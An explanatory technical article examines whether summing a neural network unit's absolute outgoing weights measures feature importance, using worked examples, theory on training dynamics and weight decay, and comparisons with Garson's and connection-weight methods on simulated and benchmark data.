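# Summed absolute weights as a measure of feature importance

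## What is the summed absolute weight score, and what could importance mean?

The summed absolute weight score ranks a neural network's inputs or hidden units by the size of their outgoing weights. A unit's score is the sum of the absolute values of those weights. The calculation needs no data and no further runs of the model, so ranking a thousand inputs of a trained network takes only a moment. Researchers use the ranking to choose which variables of a data set to keep and which parts of a network to remove, and many of them call the result "importance". That word can mean at least three different things, and a score can measure one of them well and another badly.

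### Networks, weights and regression

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. Its smallest part is a unit (called a neuron in older papers), which holds one number for each case the network processes. Units are arranged in layers: an input layer for the data, one or more hidden layers in the middle, and an output layer for the answer. *Predicting Seismic Liquefaction Using Neural Networks* (Goh, 1995) describes a small network that estimates whether the soil at a site will liquefy in an earthquake. The most successful version had eight inputs, including the earthquake's magnitude and the soil's mean grain size. It had a single hidden layer and one output unit, whose target was 1 for a site that liquefied and 0 for a site that did not.

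Every connection between two units has a numerical weight. A hidden unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a fixed curve, commonly an S-shaped one that maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. The result is the unit's activation on that case. The weight on a connection leaving a unit is called an outgoing weight, and the unit's activation times that weight is its contribution, the value the next unit receives. A unit with activation 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 2 contributes 0.2. To train the network, a program runs example cases through it, compares the output with the known answer, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Goh needed about 30,000 passes through the training cases, which took a personal computer of the time less than ten minutes.

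Regression is the older and simpler relative. Linear regression predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of the inputs,

$$y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k,$$

where each $b$ after the first is the coefficient of one input. Logistic regression handles yes-or-no outcomes. It uses the same weighted sum, but the sum gives the log-odds of the outcome, where $p$ is the probability of a yes:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k.$$

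A network without hidden layers is one of these two models, depending on whether its output unit applies an S-shaped curve. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* points out that a two-layer network, which has one hidden layer, still has one linear coefficient per input if its activation functions are linear. Each coefficient gives its input's contribution directly. This no longer holds when the activation functions are nonlinear. Beck (2024), in the R package manual *Package 'NeuralNetTools'*, calls network weights "partially analogous" to regression coefficients but notes that a network has far more of them.

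Ablation means removing a weight, a unit or a feature from a model and measuring what changes. For example, Song and Li (2019), in *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks*, remove an input variable by deleting its input unit and all of that unit's outgoing connections, then continue training the remaining network.

### The score on a small network

Write $w_{ij}$ for the weight on the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer. The score of unit $i$ is then

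$$s_i = \sum_j |w_{ij}|.$$

Take a network with three inputs and two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$.

| Input | Weight to $h_1$ | Weight to $h_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| $x_3$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The ranking is $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_3$. The score uses absolute values because weights with opposite signs can cancel. In the first row, one weight of $x_1$ is 0.5 and the other is −0.5, so they sum to zero even though $x_1$ feeds into both hidden units. Taking absolute values keeps $x_1$ from scoring zero, but it also removes the information about whether an input pushes anything up or down.

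Other ways of condensing the same table give different results. *Feature Selection Based on Sparse Neural Network Layer with Normalizing Constraints* (2020) calls the plain sum the "simplest definition" of an input's saliency and also describes a second measure, which divides each weight by the total of all weights entering the same hidden unit and takes each input's largest share. With absolute values, the totals in the example are 2.6 for $h_1$ and 0.7 for $h_2$, so $x_2$ gets 0.77, $x_1$ gets 0.71 and $x_3$ gets 0.29. The order is the same, but $x_1$ is now close to $x_2$ because it supplies most of the weight entering $h_2$. Curci, Mocanu and Pechenizkiyi (2021), in *Truly Sparse Neural Networks at Scale*, use the column totals, 2.6 and 0.7 here, to rank the hidden units. This score sums a unit's incoming weights, and it may not agree with the sum of its outgoing ones.

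All these measures stop at the first hidden layer. Suppose that the hidden units apply no curve and that the output of the example network is $0.1h_1 + 3h_2$. Multiplying everything out gives

$$y = -1.45x_1 + 0.2x_2 + 0.61x_3.$$

A one-unit change in $x_2$, the input with the highest score, now moves the output less than the same change in either of the other inputs. Song and Li raise this objection, arguing that large weights in the input layer do not mean greater importance if the weights on later connections are small.

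### From connection weights to neuron strength

People have read importance from weights for about as long as they have put neural networks to practical use outside computer science. In 1991 Garson proposed a method that follows the weights from each input through the hidden layer to the output and gives every input a percentage share. Goh modified it in 1995, in a different paper from the one on soil. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* explains the reasoning: inputs with larger connection weights transfer a more intense signal and so matter more to the model. Song and Li cite a 1995 chapter by Sen, Oliver and Sen on predicting corporate mergers as the source for the plain sum of absolute input weights, which leaves out the output side. Garson's version is still in use. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* applies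 it to a sensor that measures two similar chemicals at once. For each chemical, the method ranks that chemical's own peak current first, as a chemist would hope.

The study of networks also uses summed weights to measure importance. In *The architecture of complex weighted networks* (2004), Barrat, Barthélémy and colleagues studied 3,880 airports and weighted each link between two airports by the number of seats on direct flights. They defined an airport's strength as the sum of the weights of its links and called it a natural measure of a node's importance. The claim is easy to accept for airports because the sum is the traffic that the airport handles.

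Atashgahi, Sokar and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to neural networks in *Quick and Robust Feature Selection*, under the name "neuron strength". Their method, QuickSelection, trains a sparse denoising autoencoder, a network with few connections that learns to reconstruct clean data from noisy input. After each round of training, it deletes a fraction of the connections, those with weights closest to zero, and adds the same number at random, so an input can gain or lose connections during training. At the end, it computes $s_i$ for every input and keeps the $K$ inputs with the highest scores. In the three-input example, $K = 2$ would keep $x_2$ and $x_1$. On images of handwritten digits, the strongest inputs appear randomly scattered at first, but after a few rounds they are concentrated in the centre of the picture, where the digits are.

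A link weight in the airport network already counts seats, whereas a weight in a neural network is only a multiplier. The amount sent along a neural network connection is its contribution, which is the weight times the activation. Two units with the same strength can therefore send on very different amounts.

Such sums are used to choose inputs and also for pruning, which means deleting parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. Curci and colleagues remove hidden units with low scores during training. On a particle physics data set, this cut their network from 50,165 weights to 9,992, and accuracy went from 73.67% to 73.76%. Because training continued after the cuts, the remaining weights could adjust. The result is good evidence that the network could do without the low-scoring units, and weaker evidence that the score ranks the remaining ones correctly. The sum is also used to prune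 language models, sometimes with other measures. *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* (2025) adds up the absolute weights of each unit in the feed-forward layers, combines the sum with statistics on how active the unit is, and removes the lowest 30% in every layer.

Researchers also compare features that a model has learned rather than been given by hand. A sparse autoencoder, here, is a second network that rewrites a language model's activations as a long list of learned features, most of them zero on any given text. These features have no labels and are too numerous to inspect one by one, so a ranking or description that needs only the weights is attractive. Liu and Deng (2026) work from weights in this way in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, but they look at which words a feature's weights point towards and do not use the summed score.

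### Three meanings of importance

Model reliance is how much a model's output or error changes when someone alters or removes a feature in the model. Ablation measures this directly by removing the feature. A gentler version shuffles the values of one input across cases and compares the prediction error before and after. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* uses this method with random forests. Liu and Deng set one learned feature to zero on a text where it is active, hold the rest of the calculation fixed, and measure the change in the model's raw score for one next word. For features whose weights pointed to a coherent group of words, the median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on model and layer. For comparison features of matched norm (the overall size of a list of numbers), active at the same place in the text, it was between 0.02 and 0.13. Features of similar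 norm had very different effects on the one word tested, though the comparison features may well affect other words.

The score is a property of the model, so reliance is the meaning of importance it is most likely to track. In practice, though, weight size may not match reliance. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares two ways of pruning small networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face). The first removes units in order of their outgoing norm, which is similar to the summed score. The second is repeated ablation, which removes at each step the unit whose removal raises the training error least. In networks that spread the computation over many units, repeated ablation needed to keep far fewer units, because the outgoing norms were nearly equal and didn't show which ones the computation needed. *Where to Pay Attention in Sparse Training for Feature Selection?* (2022)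 ranks inputs by combining weight size with the sensitivity of the error to each input. When each component was dropped in turn, dropping sensitivity hurt the results most, and dropping weight size hurt mainly on data sets with few training cases.

Association with the target is how much information a feature alone gives about the quantity to be predicted. It is a property of the data, so it can be measured before training any network, for instance with correlation or with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relations. The choice of measure matters a good deal. In one simulation by Song and Li, 64 of 784 variables differed between two classes in spread but not in average. A t-test, which compares averages, found an average of 0.20 of the 64 variables per run, while a procedure built on a trained network kept 23. Beck describes the importance computed by Garson's method as "strength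 of association", which combines the first two meanings. QuickSelection shows why they should be kept separate. Its autoencoder learns only to reproduce its inputs, so there is no target for a feature to be associated with when the strengths are computed.

A feature's effect in the world is how much the outcome itself would change if someone changed the feature in reality. It may not be possible to learn this effect from the model or the data. For example, a household records its gas use every day for one winter, along with the outdoor thermometer reading, the number of scarves missing from the hall, and the thermostat setting, which nobody changes all season. A regression then predicts gas use from the other three records.

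| Input | Model reliance | Association with gas use | Effect on gas use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer reading | high | high | none |
| Missing scarves | near zero | high | none |
| Thermostat setting | none | none | high |

Gas use rises on cold days, so the model gives the thermometer reading a large weight. Heating the thermometer with a match would spoil the prediction but wouldn't change the gas bill. The scarves also go missing on cold days, so they predict gas use fairly well on their own, but they add almost nothing once the model has the temperature, and their coefficient ends up close to zero. The thermostat setting never changed, so it can't explain differences between days, and the model doesn't use it. But turning the thermostat down by two degrees is the only change on the list that would lower the bill.

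## Why might a large outgoing weight mark an important feature?

The weights leaving a feature limit how much a change in that feature can alter later parts of a trained network, so a feature with large outgoing weights can have a larger effect. Training also tends to enlarge the weights that reduce the error, while the rest stay small or disappear.

### What a change in one feature does to the next layer

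Before a hidden unit $j$ applies its curve, it holds the summed input

$$a_j = c_j + \sum_i w_{ij}x_i,$$

where $c_j$ is a constant learned in training. Raise $x_i$ by $d$ and keep every other feature fixed. Only one term of the sum moves, so $a_j$ changes by $w_{ij}d$. Adding up the sizes of these changes over the whole next layer gives

$$\sum_j |\Delta a_j| = \sum_j |w_{ij}d| = |d|\,s_i.$$

This relation is exact for any feature values and any size of $d$. In the example network of the previous section, raising $x_2$ by 0.5 changes the summed input of $h_1$ by 1 and that of $h_2$ by 0. The total change of 1 is 0.5 times the feature's score of 2. Raising $x_3$ by the same amount changes the two summed inputs by 0.05 and 0.1, a total of 0.15.

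In linear regression, the weight alone is enough to measure a feature's importance. There is only one output, so $s_i$ is the absolute value of the coefficient, which is how far the prediction moves when the input rises by one unit. Song and Li use a different measure that gives the same ranking here. They average the size of the derivative of the error with respect to each input over the training cases. For linear regression, this equals the absolute coefficient times the average size of the prediction errors, and that average is the same for every input.

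If the network has a hidden layer, the total counts a change in every hidden unit equally, so Song and Li's objection about small weights on later connections applies to it.

### From the next layer to the output

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, carry the calculation through to the output. They were looking for interactions, which are sets of inputs whose joint effect on the output is more than a sum of separate effects, and for this they needed to know how much each hidden unit matters to the output. Taking their cue from Garson's method, they multiply the tables of absolute weights layer by layer. For a network with $L$ hidden layers and one output, the aggregated weights of the units in layer $\ell$ are

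$$\mathbf{z}^{(\ell)} = |\mathbf{w}^y|^\top\,|\mathbf{W}^{(L)}|\,|\mathbf{W}^{(L-1)}|\cdots|\mathbf{W}^{(\ell+1)}|.$$

Here $\mathbf{W}^{(k)}$ holds the weights entering hidden layer $k$, $\mathbf{w}^y$ holds the weights entering the output, and the bars denote the absolute value of each entry. Layer 0 is the input layer. The formula amounts to multiplying the absolute weights along each path from a unit to the output and adding up the products.

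With one hidden layer and output weights $v_j$, the aggregated weight of input $i$ is $z_i = \sum_j |w_{ij}||v_j|$. This equals the plain score when every $|v_j| = 1$. In the earlier example with output weights 0.1 and 3, the aggregated weights of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1.55, 0.2 and 0.61, and their true effects were −1.45, 0.2 and 0.61. The aggregated weight therefore ranks the inputs correctly by size of effect, whereas the plain score ranked $x_2$ first.

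The aggregated weight also comes with a guarantee, for which one definition is needed. An activation function $\phi$ is 1-Lipschitz if

$$|\phi(p) - \phi(q)| \le |p - q|$$

for all $p$ and $q$: its output never moves further than its input did, and its slope never exceeds 1 in size. The common choices qualify. ReLU passes positive sums on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its slope is 1 or 0, and the S-shaped logistic curve has a slope of at most 1/4. The lemma of Tsang and colleagues is that with such a function, changing the value of unit $i$ by $d$, with the rest of its layer fixed, changes the output by at most $z_i|d|$.

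The proof is short, and one hidden layer is enough to show it. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output is a sum over paths, and each path contributes its weights times the slope of the curve it passes through:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j v_j\,\phi'(a_j)\,w_{ij}.$$

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, and each slope is at most 1 in size, so

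$$\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right| \le \sum_j |v_j||\phi'(a_j)||w_{ij}| \le \sum_j |v_j||w_{ij}| = z_i.$$

The argument is the same for deeper networks, where each path has more factors. ReLU has no defined slope at zero, so Tsang and colleagues approximate it with smooth 1-Lipschitz curves.

The plain score gives a weaker guarantee. If $M$ is the largest aggregated weight of any unit in the first hidden layer, then $z_i \le M s_i$ for every input. An input with a score near zero therefore can't have much effect on the output unless $M$ is very large. This supports discarding inputs with very low scores, but not calling the highest-scoring input the most important.

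### Cancellation, or why a bound is not an estimate

If the input weights and linear hidden units stay the same and both output weights are 1, then $y = h_1 + h_2$, and the plain score equals the aggregated weight.

| Input | Score and bound | Path through $h_1$ | Path through $h_2$ | Effect on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 2.0 | +2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| $x_3$ | 0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 | 0.3 |

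The network computes $y = 2x_2 + 0.3x_3$. Its output doesn't depend on $x_1$, because the two paths from $x_1$ cancel. Selecting the two inputs with the highest scores would keep $x_1$ and discard $x_3$, which the network does use. The bound is correct for all three inputs, but it is uninformative for $x_1$, where the effect is 0 and the bound is 1.0. The cancellation is lost at the step of the proof that replaces the sum with a sum of absolute values.

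How often does this happen in a trained network? Tsang and colleagues discuss a case in which two ReLU units each create an interaction and the output layer removes it again:

$$\max(t, 0) - \max(-t, 0) = t, \qquad t = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2.$$

They argue that random fluctuations make such a perfect match highly unlikely in practice. That is reasonable, but a ranking can be wrong even when the match is far from perfect. If the weights of $x_1$ in the table were 0.5 and −0.3, its score would be 0.8 but its effect would be 0.2, still smaller than the effect of $x_3$.

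The pair of ReLU units also shows that a loose bound can still rank features correctly. Only one of the two units is active at a time, so the effect of $x_1$ has size $|w_1|$, while its aggregated weight counts both units and comes to $2|w_1|$. The aggregated weight overstates the effect of $x_2$ by the same factor, so the order doesn't change. Something similar holds for random cancellation in wide layers. If an input has 1,000 paths to the output, each of size $c$ and with a random sign, the bound is $1000c$ but the effect is typically about $32c$, because a sum of $n$ random signs has a typical size of $\sqrt{n}$. An input whose paths are all twice as large will typically have twice the effect, so the score is still informative, though quite noisy. Serious errors occur when cancellation is much stronger for some inputs than for others.

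Some indirect evidence suggests that the sizes of weights alone can be quite informative. Tsang and colleagues ranked pairs of inputs by multiplying the aggregated weight of each first-layer unit by the smaller of the pair's two weights into that unit, then summing over the units. On ten artificial functions with known interactions, a true pair outranked a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for analysis of variance. This ranking uses the later layers as well as the first, so its success isn't direct evidence for a sum that stops at the first hidden layer.

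### What training does to the weights

The bound implies that an input with a large effect must have at least a moderate score. An input with no effect can still have a high score, depending on how the network was trained.

Atashgahi and colleagues argue that all weights start small and random, so every input has about the same strength at first. Training then strengthens the connections that help the network, while the others shrink until the method deletes them. They illustrate this with Madelon, an artificial data set in which 20 of the 500 features carry information and the rest are noise. They tracked the 20 inputs that their method ranked highest and the 20 that it ranked lowest. All 40 began with a strength below 5. The top group's strength then rose, while the bottom group's hardly changed.

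This result is partly built in, because the groups were chosen by strength, although a separate classifier confirmed that the top group was informative. The strength of the useless inputs did not fall to zero, perhaps in part because QuickSelection adds random connections after each round of training. The weights of these connections come from a standard normal distribution, with an average absolute value of about 0.8, and an input that contributes nothing can keep receiving new connections.

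Does ordinary training shrink useless weights at all? Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, answer this for networks with linear activation functions and squared error. They take an input that is uncorrelated with the target and with the relevant inputs. One step of full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole data set for every step, multiplies a first-layer weight on this input by

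$$1 - \eta\,a\,m.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $m$ is the average squared value of the input, and $a$ measures how strongly the later layers respond to the hidden unit that the weight feeds. The weight shrinks because an irrelevant input adds noise to the predictions, which increases the error. With $\eta = 0.1$, $a = 0.5$ and $m = 1$ the factor is 0.95, and after 100 steps less than 1% of the weight is left.

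The formula also shows when the shrinking stops. If the input is zero in every case, like a corner pixel in pictures of handwritten digits, then $m = 0$ and the weight keeps its random starting value. (The noise that a denoising autoencoder adds to its inputs probably helps, since it makes even a blank pixel vary.) If the later layers stop using the hidden unit before the weight has shrunk, then $a = 0$ and the weight stays where it is. The network then ignores the input, but the input's score can remain high.

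This second outcome is common with full-batch training. Beneventano and colleagues analyse networks in which every input has its own chain of weights, one per layer, and any of these weights can go to zero first. With two layers and ten irrelevant inputs, the chance that the first-layer weights go to zero for all ten is below one in a thousand. Mini-batch training, by contrast, computes each step from a small random sample of cases, so its steps keep fluctuating after the error has levelled off. These fluctuations continue to shrink the irrelevant first-layer weights, faster with larger steps and smaller batches. In one experiment, several networks trained from the same starting weights all reached a similar error, but the first-layer weights identified the relevant inputs only when the batches were small. A network's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether its scores reflect the importance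 of its inputs.

Weight decay makes the argument more dependable. It adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum w^2$ to the error, so each training step also multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$. Weights that do nothing to reduce the error, such as those of a pixel that is always blank, then shrink towards zero.

In a linear network, weight decay also removes cancellation. If the output weights in the table above are held at 1, the output depends only on the sum of the two weights leaving each input. The weights 0.5 and −0.5 of $x_1$ sum to zero but still add to the penalty, so decay drives both to zero. For $x_2$, two weights of 1 give the same effect of 2 as the original weights of 2 and 0, but with the smallest possible penalty, since their squares sum to 2 instead of 4. For $x_3$, the pair with the smallest penalty is 0.15 and 0.15. The scores become 0, 2 and 0.3, which equal the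 effects if we ignore the slight change that the penalty makes to the effects themselves.

The Neural Feature Ansatz, a more general version of this idea, relates two matrices. The first is built from the first-layer weights, and its diagonal holds the sum of squared outgoing weights of each input. The second is built from the derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs, and its diagonal holds their average squares. The conjecture is that after training the first matrix is proportional to some power of the second. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove it for linear networks with $L$ layers, with the power $1/L$. The relation holds throughout training if the layers start out balanced in size, and weight decay brings it about in the long run if they don't. Tansley et al. also construct networks with nonlinear activation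 functions that fit the training data arbitrarily closely but violate the relation.

A weaker result holds for nonlinear networks. In *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2022) study networks with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, training the first layer in small steps with weight decay. They prove that the first-layer weights end up close to the directions on which the target depends. If the target uses only 5 of 500 inputs, the weights leaving the other 495 come close to zero. The theorem does not rank the five inputs by importance.

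The closest link between weights and model reliance comes from Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*. Suppose that training with weight decay has reached a point where the penalised error is flat. For the weight from unit $i$, with activation $h_i$, to unit $j$, this means

$$\lambda w_{ij} + \operatorname{avg}\!\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_j}\,h_i\right) = 0,$$

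where $\ell$ is the error on one case and the average runs over the training cases. Multiply by $w_{ij}$ and add up over $j$. Since $h_i$ acts on the error through the summed inputs $a_j$, the chain rule turns the result into

$$\lambda\sum_j w_{ij}^2 = -\operatorname{avg}\!\left(h_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i}\right).$$

Ablating the unit, or setting it to zero, changes its value by $-h_i$, so the right-hand side is a linear estimate of how much this would raise the average error. Apart from the constant $\lambda$, the sum of the squared outgoing weights equals this estimate.

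The score adds absolute values instead of squares, and that can matter. A unit with a single outgoing weight of 1 and a unit with a hundred weights of 0.1 have the same sum of squares, but their scores are 1 and 10. If training penalises the absolute values instead, with $\mu\sum|w|$, the same steps lead to

$$\mu\,s_i = -\operatorname{avg}\!\left(h_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i}\right),$$

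and the score itself is proportional to the estimated cost. Tsang and colleagues trained their networks with a penalty of this kind. Straight-line estimates can be poor for a change as large as removing a unit, however, and the equations hold only once training has settled. In the image networks of Boix-Adsera and colleagues, the two sides of their equation matched badly for most of training and almost perfectly at the end.

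Even then, large weights need not mean high sensitivity on typical cases. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a small network on the target $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ with data in which nearly every case was $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. On that case, a small change in either $x_3$ or $x_4$ alone does nothing because the other is zero, while small changes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ move the output a little. But the network also has to get the product $x_3x_4$ right on about one case in 100,000, so it puts most of its first-layer weight on $x_3$ and $x_4$. The patterns of weights and average sensitivities were almost unrelated, with a similarity below 0.07 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Whether the score is wrong here depends on whether a small effect on nearly every case matters more than a large effect on very few.

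### The assumptions behind both arguments

Both arguments compare the same change $d$ in different features, which makes sense only if the features are on a common scale. A model that takes temperature in Celsius needs a weight 1.8 times as large as one that takes it in Fahrenheit to make the same predictions. Weight decay also distorts the comparison, because a length in kilometres needs a weight 1,000 times as large as the same length in metres and so incurs a penalty a million times as large. Song and Li recommend multiplying a feature's importance score by its standard deviation when ranges differ. Atashgahi and colleagues standardise most of their data sets beforehand. Hidden units are harder to put on a common scale, because with ReLU one can shrink a unit's incoming weights and enlarge its outgoing ones without changing the network's output.

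Cancellation must also be weak, or at least similar across features, and the later layers must pass the signal on. In a nearly linear network, both conditions are easy to check by multiplying the layers' weight matrices together, once with signs and once with absolute values, and comparing the results.

The remaining assumption is that the units receiving the signal are active. Song and Li point out that a neuron's outgoing weights no longer reflect its importance once the neuron is inactive, so they doubt that even products of weights along whole paths work well in deep networks. A ReLU unit with a negative summed input blocks any small change. A logistic unit with a summed input of 5 has a slope of about 0.007, so a weight of 2 into it has less effect than a weight of 0.1 into a unit whose summed input is near zero. The weights alone don't show which units are in either state, so one has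 to run data through the network to find out.

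## How well does the score find features known to matter?

Testing an importance score requires data in which the important inputs are known. Researchers can simulate such data by choosing which inputs affect the target. In real data the important inputs are unknown, so most studies train a second classifier on the inputs that the score selected and report its accuracy. The summed score has done well in some of these tests and badly in others, often because of differences in how the researchers trained the network.

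### Garson's algorithm and the connection-weight method

Some of the older evidence comes from ecology, where researchers mostly used Garson's algorithm instead of the plain sum. The algorithm takes a network with one hidden layer and divides each hidden unit's output weight $v_j$ among the inputs, in proportion to the absolute weights with which they feed that unit. The share of input $i$ is

$$G_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j |v_j|}\sum_j |v_j|\,\frac{|w_{ij}|}{\sum_k |w_{kj}|},$$

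and the shares of all inputs add up to 1. NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm* lists the limits of its implementation: it handles a single hidden layer and a single output, and it can't show whether an input pushes the output up or down. People have used the shares to discard inputs. *Feature Subset Selection for Software Cost Modelling and Estimation* (2012) trains a network to forecast the cost of software projects and eliminates the inputs that contribute least.

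The connection-weight method keeps the signs. It multiplies the two weights on each path from an input to the output and adds up the products:

$$C_i = \sum_j w_{ij}v_j.$$

NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using connection weights* notes that this method extends to several hidden layers, but warns against comparing its values between models. $C_i$ is exactly the effect of a one-unit change in the input if the network is linear, but only approximates that effect if the activation functions are curved, because it treats every hidden unit as equally responsive.

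The three-input network from the earlier sections, with linear hidden units and both output weights equal to 1, shows how far the methods can disagree. (Descriptions of Garson's algorithm differ on whether the output weights enter the final shares, but with equal output weights the result is the same.)

| Input | Summed score | Garson's share | Connection weights | Effect on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
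| $x_1$ | 1.0 | 45.3% | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 2.0 | 38.5% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| $x_3$ | 0.3 | 16.2% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Garson's algorithm ranks $x_1$ first, although the output doesn't depend on $x_1$. Part of the error comes from ignoring signs, which also distorts the summed score. The rest comes from dividing each weight by the total weight entering its hidden unit. Very little weight enters $h_2$, and most of it comes from $x_1$. Garson's algorithm counts the two hidden units equally, so a large share of the small weight entering $h_2$ counts as much as a large share of the greater weight entering the other unit. The summed score avoids this second error and at least ranks $x_2$ first.

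The methods are more likely to agree when no paths cancel. NeuralNetTools includes a sample network with two inputs and two hidden units in which the product of the weights along each of the four paths is negative. The connection weights are −0.93 and −0.21, and Garson's algorithm also ranks the first input higher.

### The 2004 simulation

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, set out to improve on a study from the year before. That study had compared eight methods on a real data set, but nobody knew the true importance of the variables, so it could show that the methods disagreed but not which was right. Olden and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation, generating artificial data at random from numerical relationships they had fixed, so that they could compare each method's ranking of the variables with the true one.

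The connection-weight method reached an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods commonly used in ecology. It was the only method that consistently ranked all the variables correctly. The others identified only the first few important variables or none. Garson's algorithm, then the most popular method in the field, performed worst.

The poor result for Garson's algorithm is also indirect evidence against the summed score, since both ignore signs. The summed score also ignores the output weights. But it doesn't divide by each hidden unit's total, and the small example shows that this division can cause much of the error. We therefore can't infer how well the plain sum performs from the figure for Garson's algorithm.

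The connection-weight method has a weakness of its own, which appears when a variable has opposite effects in different parts of its range. Many plants grow best at a middling temperature and less well on either side. A network can represent a simple version of such a response with two ReLU units:

$$y = \max(x_1, 0) + \max(-x_1, 0) + 0.5x_2 = |x_1| + 0.5x_2.$$

A third unit receives $x_2$, which is always positive here, with an incoming weight of 0.5 and an output weight of 1. The two products for $x_1$ are 1 and −1, so its connection weight is 0, while the connection weight of $x_2$ is 0.5. But a small change in $x_1$ changes the output twice as much as the same change in $x_2$, except where $x_1$ is zero. The summed score gives 2 and 0.5, and Garson's algorithm gives shares of 67% and 33%. Both correctly rank $x_1$ first because its two paths are never active together, so they never cancel.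 A simulation with many relationships like this one might well have favored a different method.

A test on simulated data also assumes that the network learned the relationship. If it didn't, a method could describe the network perfectly and still do poorly on the test. This problem arose in Song and Li's simulation, mentioned earlier, where 64 of the 784 variables differed between two classes only in spread. Their importance measure uses derivatives rather than summed weights, but the same problem applies to both. The first network, trained on all the variables, misclassified 49.42% of the test cases, which is close to guessing. It hadn't learned which variables were useful, and the procedure discarded many of the useful ones in its early steps. The final network, trained on the remaining variables, misclassified only 0.47%. Discarding variables more slowly kept more of the 64, because the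 network improved during the process. When the classes differed in their averages instead, the same procedure kept about 62 of the 64 variables, along with 7 irrelevant ones.

### The score in a sparse and a dense autoencoder

Atashgahi and colleagues tested the summed score more broadly with QuickSelection, which ranks inputs by neuron strength in a sparse denoising autoencoder. Their autoencoder had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They used eight data sets, standardising the inputs in six and rescaling them to a fixed range in the other two. They kept 50 inputs from each data set, except Madelon, from which they kept 20, and trained a classifier of 50 randomised decision trees on them. They also ran the same score on a dense autoencoder, in which every input feeds every hidden unit.

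The table gives the decision trees' average percentage accuracy over five runs. Both autoencoders trained for 100 rounds. The last column shows the best result from four competing methods that don't use the summed score.

| Data set | Inputs | Sparse network | Dense network | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-20 (photographs of objects) | 1,024 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Isolet (spoken letters) | 617 | 89.0 | 81.6 | 89.8 |
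| HAR (phone motion sensors) | 561 | 90.2 | 87.4 | 91.7 |
| Madelon (artificial) | 500 | 90.3 | 53.5 | 91.4 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 93.5 | 68.8 | 95.4 |
| SMK (gene expression) | 19,993 | 75.7 | 71.6 | 76.3 |
| GLA (gene expression) | 49,151 | 73.3 | 72.8 | 71.7 |
| PCMAC (newsgroup posts) | 3,289 | 58.0 | 58.1 | 59.9 |

In Atashgahi and colleagues' results, the sparse network beats the dense one on six of the eight data sets after 100 rounds, ties on COIL-20 and trails by a tenth of a point on PCMAC, although they conclude that it wins on all eight. The two wins on gene expression data mean little, because the test sets hold only 38 and 36 people, so one person changes the accuracy by almost three points. On Isolet, Madelon and MNIST, however, the sparse network wins by a wide margin. Both networks used the same formula for the score, so the difference must come from the weights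 that training produced.

The sparse network's scores did well but were not clearly the best. At least one competitor did better on six of the eight data sets, mostly by a point or two. But the competitors' failures were worse. For example, the Laplacian score, which ranks inputs from the data alone, led on Madelon with 91.4% but scored only 20.7% on MNIST. Atashgahi and colleagues also tried counting an input's connections instead of summing their weights, which gave less accurate and less stable results.

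### Madelon

Madelon is worth examining closely because its informative inputs are known. It has 20 informative inputs and 480 that are noise. Of the informative inputs, 15 are linear combinations of the other 5. Madelon has two classes, so guessing gets about half the cases right.

Atashgahi and colleagues sorted the 500 inputs by strength in the trained sparse network. They then removed inputs one at a time, weakest first, and trained a new set of decision trees after each removal. Accuracy rose until it peaked with 480 inputs removed. When they removed the strongest inputs first, the trees did no better than guessing after 20 removals. This is strong evidence that the top 20 contained nearly all the informative inputs, because the trees could still have beaten guessing if several of those inputs had ranked lower.

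The experiment can't show whether the order within the top 20 was right, and a right order may not exist. Five of the combinations usually contain the same information as the original five inputs, so many different small subsets would work equally well.

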